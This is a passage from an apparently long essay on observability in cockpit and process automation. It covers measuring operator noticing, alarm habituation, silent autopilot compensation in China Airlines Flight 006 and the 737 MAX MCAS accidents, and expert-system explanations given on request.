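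Researchers can also measure how long people take to notice a change, but the average is misleading if it leaves out those who never notice. Suppose that nine out of ten operators notice a fault on one display, after six seconds on average, and five out of ten notice it on another, after three. The second display has the shorter average but is worse, because half the operators miss the fault. It makes more sense to measure how many people notice in time to act.

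Neither measure shows whether people understand what they noticed. To test understanding, a researcher can stop the simulation, blank the screens and ask what will happen next. A pilot who says "we'll stay level" when the crew has planned a descent understands what VNAV ALT means, whether or not they can recall the label. Predicting correctly is closer to the "cognitive work" in Woods and Sarter's definition than detecting a change is, but experienced pilots may predict correctly from memory, with no help from the display.

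The wording of the question matters a great deal. Pilots who are asked "Which pitch mode is on?" learn that pitch modes are important, and after the first interruption they will probably watch the label. Scores on such questions show whether people can find data when they know what to look for. Such questions are a fair test of data availability, or of a display meant for use on request, but they can make a display look far more observable than it would be in ordinary use.

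Questionnaires take even less effort to run. The students in the air-taxi experiment rated the vibration system 86.5 out of 100 for usability, and their average trust score was 5.9 out of 7, but the experiment found no significant effect on their response times. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) recommends a green border around the relevant flight data when the mode changes, on the grounds that it would greatly reduce perceived workload and increase situation awareness. Pilots can judge their own workload better than anyone else can, but they are poor judges of their own awareness, because a pilot who missed a mode change does not know there was anything to report.

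A computer model can narrow down the designs before anyone recruits pilots. Wickens and colleagues simulated an eye that moves around the cockpit according to how conspicuous each place is, how much effort it takes to look there, how often something changes there and how much it matters. An event counts as missed if the eye does not reach it within 7.5 seconds. The predicted miss rate was within 14 percentage points of the real one in all six conditions compared, and within 7 points in four.

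This is useful for spotting a bad layout, but looking counts as noticing in the model. The nine 747 pilots who looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing about it would have counted as noticing it. The only firm basis for the 7.5-second time limit is that it fitted earlier data best.

### Interruptions, false alarms and habituation

Drawing attention to one thing takes it away from another. Sarter describes a 1999 study by McFarlane that compared ways of interrupting people. When people had to respond immediately, they dealt with the interruption promptly but made more errors in the task they had left. When they could choose when to respond, they were most accurate on continuous tasks but might leave the interruption too long.

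The second arrangement is a sensible compromise between forcing information on people and providing it only on request. People know that details are available and can view them when they want.

A signal can also show how likely a failure is. Sarter cites Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), who studied alarms that distinguish possible, probable and certain failures. When people were busy, these alarms were better than ordinary ones at helping them decide whether to interrupt what they were doing.

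False and unnecessary signals are harder to deal with. Suppose a flight has 30 mode changes and the pilots expect 28 of them. If a wristband vibrates for every change, only two of the vibrations will give them new information. After a few months they may well stop paying attention to it. The experiments with vibration were too short to reveal such habituation, so near-perfect detection in the simulator is weak evidence of what pilots would detect after wearing the device for a year.

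Changes that nobody commanded are not always the ones that surprise people, so vibrating only for those changes could produce unnecessary alerts and miss changes that pilots need to notice. Pilots usually expect the automation to level off at the selected altitude, though it does so without a new command. At Bangalore, the mode change followed directly from something the pilot did, so a wristband programmed to ignore changes that follow a pilot's input might not have vibrated.

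Sklar and Sarter's pilots sometimes failed to feel the vibration while they were moving the controls with the arm that received it, and the aircraft's own vibration could mask it. People also detect a signal faster when it comes through the sense they expect than when it comes through another. Sarter warns that if most alerts arrive as vibrations, people may become worse at catching those that arrive in some other way.

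### When the model of what is expected is wrong

Event timelines, ecological displays and predicted paths all compare what is happening with what should be happening. They can mislead people if their account of what should be happening is wrong.

A faulty sensor can make the display show a problem that does not exist. In the tank example, suppose the outflow is really 9 litres a second but a faulty meter reads 7. The display will show the same 2 litres a second missing, and the operator may look for a leak. The display still helps somewhat, because the mismatch is a sign that something needs fixing. Operators who know that a bad sensor can cause the mismatch have a good chance of finding the real fault.

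An error is more dangerous when the display shows that all is well. Suppose an air traffic controller clears a crew to descend to 10,000 feet and a pilot enters 11,000 by mistake. The aircraft follows its predicted path exactly and levels off at 11,000 feet. A display that highlights departures from the plan will highlight nothing, and a crew that has learned to rely on it may be less likely to check. The computer has no record of the controller's instruction, but the crew heard it, so showing the target altitude prominently on the path gives them a chance to catch the error.

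## Automation that compensates silently, from a 1985 Boeing 747 upset to the 737 MAX

An autopilot can make a flight look normal when it isn't, because it cancels disturbances. If something starts to roll the aircraft to the right, the autopilot applies just enough left control to keep the wings level. The pilots see level wings whether the autopilot is using a tenth of its available control or nearly all of it. They may learn about the disturbance only when it exceeds what the autopilot can correct, and then they have to take over an aircraft that is already leaving its path.

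In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), which the Royal Society published in 1990, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that inappropriate feedback was the real fault in accidents that critics blamed on too much automation. One of his main examples was China Airlines Flight 006.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985 a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses data from the flight recorder to reconstruct what happened next.

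With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot would counter this mainly with the rudder, which this autopilot couldn't use. The autopilot could counter it only by turning the control wheel left, up to 22.9 degrees, to move panels on the wings.

| Time | Wheel turned left by | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 31% | 2° left |
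| 10:13:10 | about 20° | 87% | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | 100% | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° | 100% | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° | 96% | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20°, returning to centre | 87% | 64° right |

In the first three rows, the autopilot's control input more than triples while the bank changes by about one degree. If d is the control needed to cancel a disturbance and L is the autopilot's limit, the uncorrected part is zero while d is below L and d − L after that. The aircraft's movement therefore gives almost no sign that d is growing until d exceeds L.

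The NTSB found that the only signs of worsening control of the aircraft were the falling airspeed and the turning control wheel. The wheel was right in front of the captain, but he did not regularly scan it and his hands were not on it. The investigators wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

The captain disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50, 67 seconds after it reached its limit, to lower the nose faster and regain speed. The wheel returned to centre within about four seconds, which removed the correction that had been resisting the roll. The recorder then shows the wheel turned as much as 59 degrees to the right, the direction the aircraft was already rolling. The 747 rolled over, its nose dropped as far as 68 degrees below the horizon, and the captain regained control only at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured. Woods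 and Sarter call this kind of handover a bumpy transfer of control.

### What the crew did and did not know

Norman wrote that the crew was unaware of the developing problem and had too little time once the autopilot reached its limit. The accident report contradicts the first claim. The flight engineer saw that the engine was not responding, told the captain that it had flamed out and tried to restart it, and the first officer warned that the airspeed was falling. The report also casts some doubt on the second claim, because more than three minutes passed between the loss of thrust and the loss of control, and the autopilot did not disconnect by itself.

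So the crew knew about the engine problem but not how much the autopilot was correcting for it. This explains only the first part of the accident. After 10:13:58 the aircraft was banking to the right, and the captain's attitude indicator showed this for 52 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot. The instrument was next to the airspeed indicator he was watching.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor the instruments. They listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The training manual's procedure for losing an engine with the autopilot on was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disengage the autopilot. Crews on two earlier flights had lost thrust on the same engine and continued safely. The investigators also considered fatigue, since it was 2:14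 a.m. in Taipei, but did not think it explained the captain's mistakes.

This is a serious argument that the captain was responsible, but it does not refute Norman. The investigators thought that a captain flying by hand would have been more alert to the growing imbalance because he would have had to correct it himself, whereas with the autopilot on, he had to think of checking the wheel.

### A fuel leak and a silent captain

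Norman's second example is a clearer case of silent compensation. In a 1987 incident report, a three-engine airliner had levelled off at 35,000 feet when its second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was dropping, although all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from the cabin, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. With the autopilot off, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

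All three crew members could see the turned wheel, but neither pilot mentioned it until the second officer had raised the fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the wheel. One informal trial is not much evidence, but the second officer in the simulator had read the report of the incident and had good reason to know where to look.

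Norman then imagines two captains. One hands control to an autopilot and the other to a first officer, and both aircraft slowly go out of balance. The autopilot corrects without alerting the crew, but the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Both captains have delegated the flying, so Norman concludes that delegation does not cause the trouble.

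People don't always provide that commentary, as another of Norman's cases shows. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated on the approach. The first officer got no reply to his callouts, but this captain hardly ever replied. The captain also often flew low, and he was president of the airline. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took 30 seconds to four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

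These cases support Norman's claim that feedback can fail even without automation. They also weaken the comparison with the talkative first officer, who is a better colleague than most.

Norman argued that feedback is missing because the automation doesn't need it. A designer asked for a device that keeps the wings level has done the job once the device does that. He thought automation was at an awkward intermediate stage, able to take over the work but not to recognise and report that the work was becoming unusual. Programming an autopilot to report one particular imbalance would be easy, but he saw no general method that would also handle slightly different problems.

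### Feedback about effort

Woods and Sarter turned this into a target for designers. They wanted displays and warnings to indicate three things:

- the automation is having trouble handling the situation, as it might in turbulence
- it is taking extreme action or approaching the end of its authority, meaning the range of control it is able or allowed to use
- two parties, such as a pilot and an automatic system, are competing for control of the same surface

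They thought a simple alarm at a fixed threshold would be too crude, and Flight 006 shows why. An alarm at 30 per cent of the autopilot's limit would have sounded by about 10:12:30, but it might also sound on many bumpy flights when nothing was wrong, and crews would learn to ignore it. An alarm at 100 per cent would rarely sound without good reason, but on Flight 006 it would have sounded only at 10:13:43, when the autopilot could correct no further. In a faster-developing failure, the crew might have no time to respond to it. A fixed threshold also doesn't distinguish a brief correction for a gust from one that is rising steadily towards the limit.

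A signal that is on whenever the automation acts has the opposite fault. Woods and Sarter give the example of a sound that plays whenever the automation is trimming, which means adjusting the aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. Trimming is routine, so the sound would mostly mean that the automation was doing its job. It might also distract pilots during an emergency.

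They proposed feedback that escalates in stages. On Flight 006, for instance, a small bar could have shown how much of the limit was in use. If the wheel turned at a steady rate between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10, it passed the halfway point at about 10:12:50. A more noticeable cue could have appeared then, triggered by both the level and its steady rise. This would have been 53 seconds before the limit was reached and two minutes before the captain disconnected the autopilot. A stronger warning could have followed near the limit.

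Such a display would partly address Norman's worry about the next problem. A failed engine, ice on one wing and a fuel leak all make the autopilot work harder, so a measure of its effort can reveal trouble that no designer foresaw. The display would not identify the cause, and the captain of Flight 006 might have overlooked the display while focused on the airspeed. Woods and Sarter left open how strong, early and detailed such feedback should be.

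### Lion Air Flight 610

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), meant to make it handle like the previous generation of 737s. When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, appeared too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the Indonesian investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor among nine factors that contributed to the first of two crashes.

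On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. During the take-off run, its two angle-of-attack sensors already differed by about 21 degrees. The flight data recorder stored this difference, but nothing in the cockpit showed it, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

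As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. Messages then appeared that the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes, and another concerned the pressure used to set the feel of the controls. The faulty sensor caused all of these warnings, but none of them identified it. Barshi, Degani and colleagues emphasise in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the crew's confusion began at this point, before MCAS had done anything.

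Raising the flaps armed MCAS, which pushed the nose down. The captain had the flaps partly lowered again, which stopped MCAS. Barshi and colleagues point out that the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed partly lowered. But this crew did not know that MCAS existed, and nothing in the cockpit connected the flaps with the nose-down movement. The crew raised the flaps again, and MCAS resumed.

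For the next few minutes the captain cancelled each activation by trimming the nose back up with a thumb switch. After 21 activations he handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. Because the captain had been compensating silently, the aircraft seemed to be in trim when the first officer took over.

The captain had kept the trim setting above 5 units, where a higher number means more nose-up. Soon after the handover, an eight-second activation lowered it from 5.4 to 3.4, and the first officer raised it only to 3.6. As further activations followed, the first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft kept descending.

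Pulling back was a sensible reaction, because moving the column against the trim on a 737 normally operates a switch that stops the electric trim motor. Boeing made this switch inactive whenever MCAS was operating, because MCAS was designed to work while the pilot was pulling back. The same pull would stop a runaway autopilot but not MCAS. Barshi and colleagues describe the system as predictable to its designers but unpredictable to a pilot who couldn't tell which part was moving the stabiliser. They class this as a mode problem, like those on earlier airliners.

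Pilots could always see one sign of MCAS, a hand-operated wheel in the cockpit that is connected to the stabiliser by cables and turns as the stabiliser moves. But the wheel also turns on ordinary flights when other automatic systems trim the aircraft, so, like the trimming sound Woods and Sarter describe, it showed activity but not whether that activity was abnormal.

### The alert that did not appear

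The certified design of the MAX included a message, AOA DISAGREE, to alert pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors did not match. But the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which most of the fleet lacked, including Lion Air's aircraft. Neither Boeing nor the American regulator, the FAA, caught the error before the MAX entered service. Boeing later found the error, decided it was not a safety issue, and scheduled the correction for the next update of the display software.

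One more message might not have helped the crew much, since they already had several. The AOA DISAGREE alert might have mattered more on the ground, where an engineer has time to follow up a message that would be nearly useless to a pilot in the first minute of a flight. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, and the engineer who then worked on it followed the procedure for disagreeing altitudes. Neither that procedure nor the one for disagreeing airspeeds required a test of the sensor values. The AOA DISAGREE procedure did, and KNKT concluded that the missing alert had contributed to the engineer's failure to fix the sensor.

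The crew of the previous flight survived the fault. An off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving, much as Norman's second officer had spoken up about the fuel. The captain switched off the electric trim, and the problem stopped. When he switched it back on, the nose went down again, so he left it off and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

That crew had found a way to control the aircraft but did not understand what was wrong with it. In the technical log, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude messages and the pressure light. He left out the shaking column, the runaway trim and the use of the cut-off switches, which were back in their normal position when the engineer arrived.

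### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators' finding that MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false angle-of-attack data.

Lack of knowledge about MCAS was less of a problem here. According to Barshi and colleagues, this crew supposedly knew about the system and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, from April 2019, describes the crew using the cut-off switches. The first officer then tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. Electric trim later came back on, and the automation pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed even though the crew had recognised the problem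 and knew how to switch the system off.

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, by Sidney Dekker and Woods (2024) in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, centres on these two accidents. The automation was wrong because its actions were correct for a situation it was not in, strong because it had a great deal of authority, and silent because it gave little sign of what it was doing. In a later talk, Woods (2025) traced the concern to Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the actual world.

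On Flight 006, the 747's autopilot was countering a real imbalance and ran out of control authority. MCAS was responding to an imbalance that did not exist, and each activation made the aircraft harder to fly. A gauge of how much correction the autopilot was applying suits Flight 006, but Woods and Sarter's sign of competition for control fits MCAS better, because a display could have shown that an automatic system was repeatedly trimming nose-down while the pilot trimmed nose-up.

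### Four problems that need different remedies

"Silent" covers several problems that are easy to run together. Better observability would solve only some of them.

| Problem | China Airlines 006 | The 737 MAX accidents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data: the crew could not get the information at all | Little of importance | Lion Air's crew had no account of MCAS, no sensor alert and an incomplete log | Full manuals and logs, a working alert |
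| Poor observability: the information was there but took too much work to notice or interpret | The turned wheel showed the autopilot's effort | The trim wheel turned, but nothing showed which system was turning it or why | Graded feedback that identifies the system and its effort |
| Poor directability: the crew could not easily redirect the automation | Not a main factor, as pilots could trim the rudder themselves | Pulling back did not stop MCAS, and the cut-off switches also removed the pilots' electric trim | A way to restrain MCAS alone |
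| Inadequate control authority: the available controls were too weak | The autopilot had no rudder, but the pilots did | With enough nose-down trim, pulling on the column could not hold the nose up | A limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser |

The 21-degree difference between Lion Air's sensors was available only in Woods and Sarter's very weak sense, because the data was present on the aircraft, in the recorder. The pilots could not have seen it even on request, and no amount of skill or attention would have made up for that.

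### Sensors, certification and crew response

In a competing account, displays played a much smaller part. On this view, a system with so much authority should never have depended on one sensor, and certification should have caught this. Boeing's statement on the Indonesian report said that MCAS would now act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to false data, and would never move the stabiliser further than the pilots could counter with the column. These changes fit the argument well because they protect a crew even if it notices nothing. Boeing also promised new manuals and training.

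Indonesian investigators also examined the pilots' performance. The captain of Flight 610 called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not perform them and took about four minutes to find the checklist. Training records showed earlier difficulty with checklists and aircraft handling. Neither pilot declared an emergency, and the air traffic controller gave them eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) sums up the findings as a combination of design, certification, maintenance and pilot error.

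The dispute over the crew's role was sharper in the Ethiopian case. Flightradar24 notes that the American and French investigators took the very unusual step of publishing separate comments on the final report, which had named only MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB (2023) said the report paid too little attention to human performance.

The safe landing at Jakarta is the best evidence that crew response mattered, but it does not allow a fair comparison of the two crews. The earlier crew had a third pilot in the cockpit and had discussed the aircraft's faults with an engineer before leaving. The situation may also partly explain the first officer's trouble with the checklist. Barshi and colleagues think it was probably a symptom of stress, as a stall warning was sounding continuously while the aircraft was just above the ground.

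Boeing's changes to MCAS would very probably have prevented both crashes, whereas better feedback only might have. When engineers can foresee a fault, removing the automation's ability to do harm is more reliable than helping people notice the fault. Boeing's changes would still not have cleared up the confusion on Flight 610, where the captain's column would have shaken and the instruments would have disagreed as before. The crew would have had to work out which side was right, but in an aircraft they could fly.

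### What the flight recorders held

After Flight 006, the NTSB used flight recorder data to animate six and a half minutes of the flight. The animation showed the aircraft from behind, with its bank and pitch, beside the control wheel position and engine thrust. Investigators could watch the wheel turn further and further while the aircraft stayed nearly level. The recorder had stored this data as it happened, but crews do not read flight recorders in flight, and the captain had no comparable picture.

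Even the investigators had an incomplete record. Violent forces during the dive interrupted the flight data. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes and continued running until after the landing, so it recorded over the crew's conversation from the upset.

DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018) reported on 28 November, within a month of the crash, that data from the flight recorder showed the pilots struggling against an automatic system that kept pushing the nose down. The recorder also contained data from the flight from Denpasar, with the same false sensor reading and nose-down trim. That data was on board when Flight 610 took off, but the engineer in Jakarta had worked from the captain's three log entries.

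## Explanations delivered on request

The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 could not ask the aircraft why its nose kept going down. Medical computer programs had been able to answer this kind of question since the 1970s. Access on request should work better with such programs than with raw readings, because the program composes the answer and users don't have to piece it together themselves. If even these answers do not make automation observable, raw numbers that users have to find through a menu are unlikely to do so.

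### Expert systems that answered "why"

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. One of the first, MYCIN, came from Stanford University and recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It prompted the physician for facts about the patient, and the physician could type "WHY" instead of answering. MYCIN then displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing "WHY" again displayed the goal that this rule served, and each further "WHY" moved up the chain of rules and goals. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the physician could type "HOW" to see the rules that had led to it.

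*Cooperative problem solving and explanation* (Karsenty and Brezillon, 1995) describes the usual course of a session with an expert system. The user starts the session, and the program controls which data to collect and offers a solution. After the program offers a solution, the user may ask for an explanation, if the program can give one, and then accepts or overrides the solution.

Early explanations were little more than a record of the rules the program had used. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, showed in 1983 why this could mislead. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism. The age check was meant to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a physician reading the rule might take it for a medical finding. Another rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight without giving the reason, which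 is that the drug stains growing teeth.

In *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) explained why programs that could describe their steps often couldn't justify them. The usual method of producing explanations was to convert the program's code into English, but the reasons for the steps were often known only to the programmer and not recorded in the code. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, kept the underlying medical knowledge so that it could justify a step as well as describe it.

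Other researchers tailored the answer to the reader. Karsenty and Brezillon describe a system by Wallis and Shortliffe in which users rated their own expertise and the detail they wanted, each from 1 to 10. Cécile Paris found that encyclopaedias describe an object's parts for knowledgeable readers but explain how it works for novices, and built a program that did the same. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris reports on a later project that also worked on follow-up questions, so that users who did not understand the first answer could keep asking.

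This work improved the answers, but users still had to come up with the questions. Karsenty and Brezillon report that users of advice-giving systems often ask the wrong question because they do not know what information they need. A human adviser can make up for this by working out what the person is trying to do. Karsenty and Brezillon also describe a study of technicians who used an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. Different technicians described the same fault differently, some in ways the developer had not expected, and this led the program in the wrong direction. A technician could have used a "why" command to expose the misunderstanding, but only if they already suspected one.

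### Fault management while the process keeps running

A physician had time to read MYCIN's answer because the consultation stopped until the next reply, whereas a spacecraft keeps running while its controllers read. In *Making intelligent systems team players*, Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (1991) evaluated NASA's intelligent systems for managing faults in real time to learn how such programs should work with their users.

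Suppose one of these programs detects low pressure in a cooling loop, switches to a backup pump and adds "pump B started" to its list of messages. A controller notices the message two minutes later and asks for the reason. The program displays "pressure low in pump A". This is true, but by now the temperature may be rising because pump B is failing too, and the controller has just been reading about the earlier fault.

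In a 1992 follow-up paper, Malin and colleagues proposed treating the user as one of the subsystems in a larger system of people and programs. Designers would then have to work out what information the person and the program need to exchange, separately from choosing the displays and controls. Adding a control such as a "why" button does not settle which of the program's conclusions a controller needs to know about, or when.

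Potter and colleagues built a function-based display for a spacecraft's thermal control system, which also showed otherwise hidden information from a diagnostic program. A controller looking at the cooling function could come across the program's diagnosis there, without opening a separate explanation. This puts the diagnosis in context, though the controller still has to look at the right function.

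### How anaesthetists explain themselves

Leila Johannesen, who had worked on the 1991 NASA report, then studied people who manage a changing process together. For *Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations* (1994), Johannesen, Cook and Woods observed anaesthetists during brain surgery and compared their cooperation with the use of an artificial intelligence system that provides diagnoses and explanations. They paid particular attention to how the anaesthetists helped one another stay aware of the patient's condition and of the reasoning about it. "Grounding" is a term from the study of conversation for how people build the shared knowledge that lets them understand each other.

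An exchange from this research, which Gary Klein, Woods and two colleagues discussed in 2005, shows how brief an explanation can be. A senior anaesthetist returned to the operating room mid-case and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the patient's heart rate was fast. The junior anaesthetist replied that this was better than "nice and bradycardic", meaning that a slow one would have been worse. The reply would not help an outsider much, but it was enough for the two physicians because they knew the case.

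On returning to the room, the senior anaesthetist saw the heart rate, commented on what was unusual about it, and got an explanation straight away without asking "why". An expert system of the period would have waited for a command before explaining. The explanation came when it was most useful, because their picture of the case was out of date.

Experts in other fields also volunteer explanations. Karsenty and Brezillon cite a study by Darses and colleagues of an experienced network designer who advised less experienced ones. The less experienced designers seldom asked for a solution and instead proposed partial solutions, which the expert assessed. Whenever the assessment was negative, the expert gave a reason and often suggested an alternative. In surgical training, supervisors volunteer advice far more often than trainees request it, usually when they see something is not going well.

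In each case the explanation comes when one person's expectations differ from another's judgement. A program that worked this way would need some idea of what its user expects. Human teams are imperfect at explaining things to each other. The captain in Norman's account of the 1979 Cape Cod crash hardly ever replied to his first officer, and operating teams regularly fail to pass on information that matters to a colleague. An observational study of people who explain things well is a reason to build and test such programs, but it cannot show that the programs would help.

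### Why a request may never come

Woods and colleagues state the objection to explanations on request in their 1998 report on data overload. If a display "only shows us what we expect to see or ask for", they write, it "is merely making data available". They first cite the statistician John Tukey, who thought a picture was most valuable when it forces people to notice something they never expected.

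Users ask for an explanation only when they have a reason to. According to *Uncommon ground*, a paper on explanations from robots and other personal AI systems, if users ask because they expected the system to behave differently, its beliefs or knowledge must disagree with theirs in some way, and the explanation should help them find the disagreement. This goal is sensible, but users who ask for that reason have already noticed that something is off. The pilot at Bangalore was wrong about the mode but had no reason to ask about it.

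The decision to ask can be written as a simple comparison. Let p be the person's own estimate of the chance that an explanation will reveal something they need to act on, b the benefit if it does, and c the cost of asking and reading. Asking is worthwhile when

p × b > c

Suppose that reading an explanation takes 10 seconds and catching a fault early saves 10 minutes. Asking for the explanation is then worthwhile if p, the chance that it leads to catching a fault early, is above 1 in 60. During an emergency, taking 10 seconds away from other work might do as much harm as a minute's delay on a quiet day, and p would have to be above 1 in 10. This is another example of the escalation principle, because the trouble that creates the need for an explanation also makes it more harmful to take the time to read one.

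The benefit may also rise in an emergency, so a busy operator can still be right to stop and ask. But an operator who is sure that all is well still has no reason to ask, because when p is zero, the left side is zero however large the benefit is. A simpler menu or a shorter answer doesn't change this, since it only lowers c.

Another problem is that many explanations concern a choice the program has already made, while Christoffersen and Woods want users to see what automation is doing and what it will do next. For example, "Airspeed was too low for the selected climb" correctly explains why an aircraft switched from vertical speed mode to level change mode. But it omits that the rate of climb will now vary, which the pilot may need to know more than the reason for the switch.

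A program can answer questions about the future. The questions that Karsenty and Brezillon list as ones competent users want answered include what would happen if the user took a certain step and what its side effects would be. The answers are more useful to an operator than a trace of the rules the program has already applied, but the questions are harder to think of, because the operator must have the step in mind before asking about its side effects.

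Woods and Sarter add that insight into a program's reasoning does little for people who cannot influence it. This objection concerns directability, so it does not count against the explanation's contribution to observability. It helps explain why people might stop asking, because a correct answer they cannot use lowers b.

### The case for counting requests

Woods and Sarter's account leaves room for requests, since it relies partly on a user who knows when to look. In the good human teams they describe, a supervisor may learn of growing trouble when a partner comments on the increasing effort, or may notice the extra effort and ask about the difficulty, investigate, or step in.

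A supervisor can also learn what a partner is doing by asking for an explanation. The partner can still reasonably be called observable, because its visible effort prompts the question. The answer supplies what effort alone cannot show, such as the cause. Nobody could display every cause permanently, and trying to would overwhelm the supervisor with information, as the alarm panel at Three Mile Island overwhelmed its operators.

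Woods and Sarter, however, add the condition that the supervisor and partner work "in an open environment". A supervisor can see a colleague lean on the controls, reread a checklist or stop talking. Software working hard looks the same as idle software unless a designer has displayed the difference. On China Airlines Flight 006, a "why" button beside a clear gauge of the autopilot's effort could have been part of an observable system, because the rising gauge would have given the captain something to ask about. If the button had been beside an instrument showing nearly level wings instead, it would have made the answer available without prompting the captain to ask for it.

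People can also ask out of habit. Pilots run checklists and nurses ask standard questions at shift changes, whether or not they suspect anything. Such routines avoid the problem of p being close to zero, but they add a delay. If an operator checks every 10 minutes and a fault can start at any moment, the average wait until the next check is 5 minutes. If the fault needs attention within 4 minutes, a routine check will come soon enough only 40 per cent of the time. Routine checks therefore suit slow processes, such as a small leak from a tank, far better than fast ones, such as an aircraft's final approach.

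The best answer to the objection is therefore that a request can complete observability, provided something else prompts the person to ask in time. Whether that happens depends on how displays, people and routines work together, so it can't be judged from the explanation alone. Designers can therefore rely on requests, but they must specify what will prompt the user to ask, not just that the user can always do so.

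Timing is the harder part of the condition to meet. The pilots whose aircraft stayed level past the descent point started asking why too late. Asking would have helped them only if they had noticed the problem, asked, read the answer and acted before reaching that point.

### An overview first, with details on demand

Many designers try to combine an overview, which prompts users to look further, with details supplied on request. In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman summed up this approach as overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand.

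Nolan (2023) gave similar advice in a talk to engineers who keep large online services running. She recommended that tools summarise to avoid overwhelming operators, let operators drill down to every detail, including exact times, and give the reason for each automated action. She also warned against summaries that strongly suggest a cause. An operator who reads "database overload" at the top of the screen will probably open the database's details and may not look anywhere else.

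NASA's work on automated spacecraft took a similar approach. *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy*, by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson, describes control software that reconfigures a vehicle's systems and handles routine faults by itself. Separate assistants summarise the situation for the software's human supervisors, who then do not have to reconstruct events by querying it.

Such a summary passes the noticing test only if it shows what should make people curious. If a program normally takes about two corrective actions an hour and has just taken fourteen, "14 automatic actions, all successful" is accurate but reassuring, while "14 automatic actions, usually 2" gives the reader a reason to open the details.

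Choosing what to summarise can fail in the same way as ranking alarms. On Flight 006, an overview of altitude, heading and bank would have looked almost normal for more than a minute while the autopilot used up its available control. A captain who trusted the overview would have had less reason to look at the control wheel. Designers who show details only on request rely on the overview to reveal any trouble that matters.

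Another design is a timeline of past events that users can explore. Chang, Scott and Hancock built one for groups who work around a computerised table, for example in emergency response. The system can change things by itself, and people who get too little feedback become confused about its current state. *Usage of Interactive Event Timelines in Collaborative Digital Tabletops with Automation* reports a user study of how different versions of the timeline affected situation awareness. A visible timeline has an advantage over a "why" command because a new mark on it can catch someone's eye.

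A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates how much depends on the prompt. Suppose an explanation reveals nine in ten errors to anyone who reads it.

| Arrangement | Faulty decisions for which people read the explanation | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| On request, with nothing to prompt a request | 20% | 18% |
| Always shown, but people often skip it | 50% | 45% |
| On request, with an overview that flags most faulty decisions | 80% | 72% |

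An explanation given on request can therefore do worse or considerably better than one that is always visible. If the overview flags the wrong decisions, the result in the last row drops back towards the result in the first.

### What experiments have measured

In a 1999 review of research on explanations from expert systems, Shirley Gregor and Izak Benbasat concluded that people want explanations when they perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. They also concluded that people will not use explanations that take too much effort to get, and recommended providing them automatically where this would not be very intrusive. The first conclusion is consistent with the objection that people have no reason to ask about a change they haven't noticed.

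Later experiments have measured quite different things under the heading of "better explanations", and only some of these bear on noticing.

| Outcome | What a good result shows | Bearing on noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or trust | People like the system or feel able to rely on it | None |
| Agreement with advice | The explanation persuades people | None, unless the researchers separate good advice from bad |
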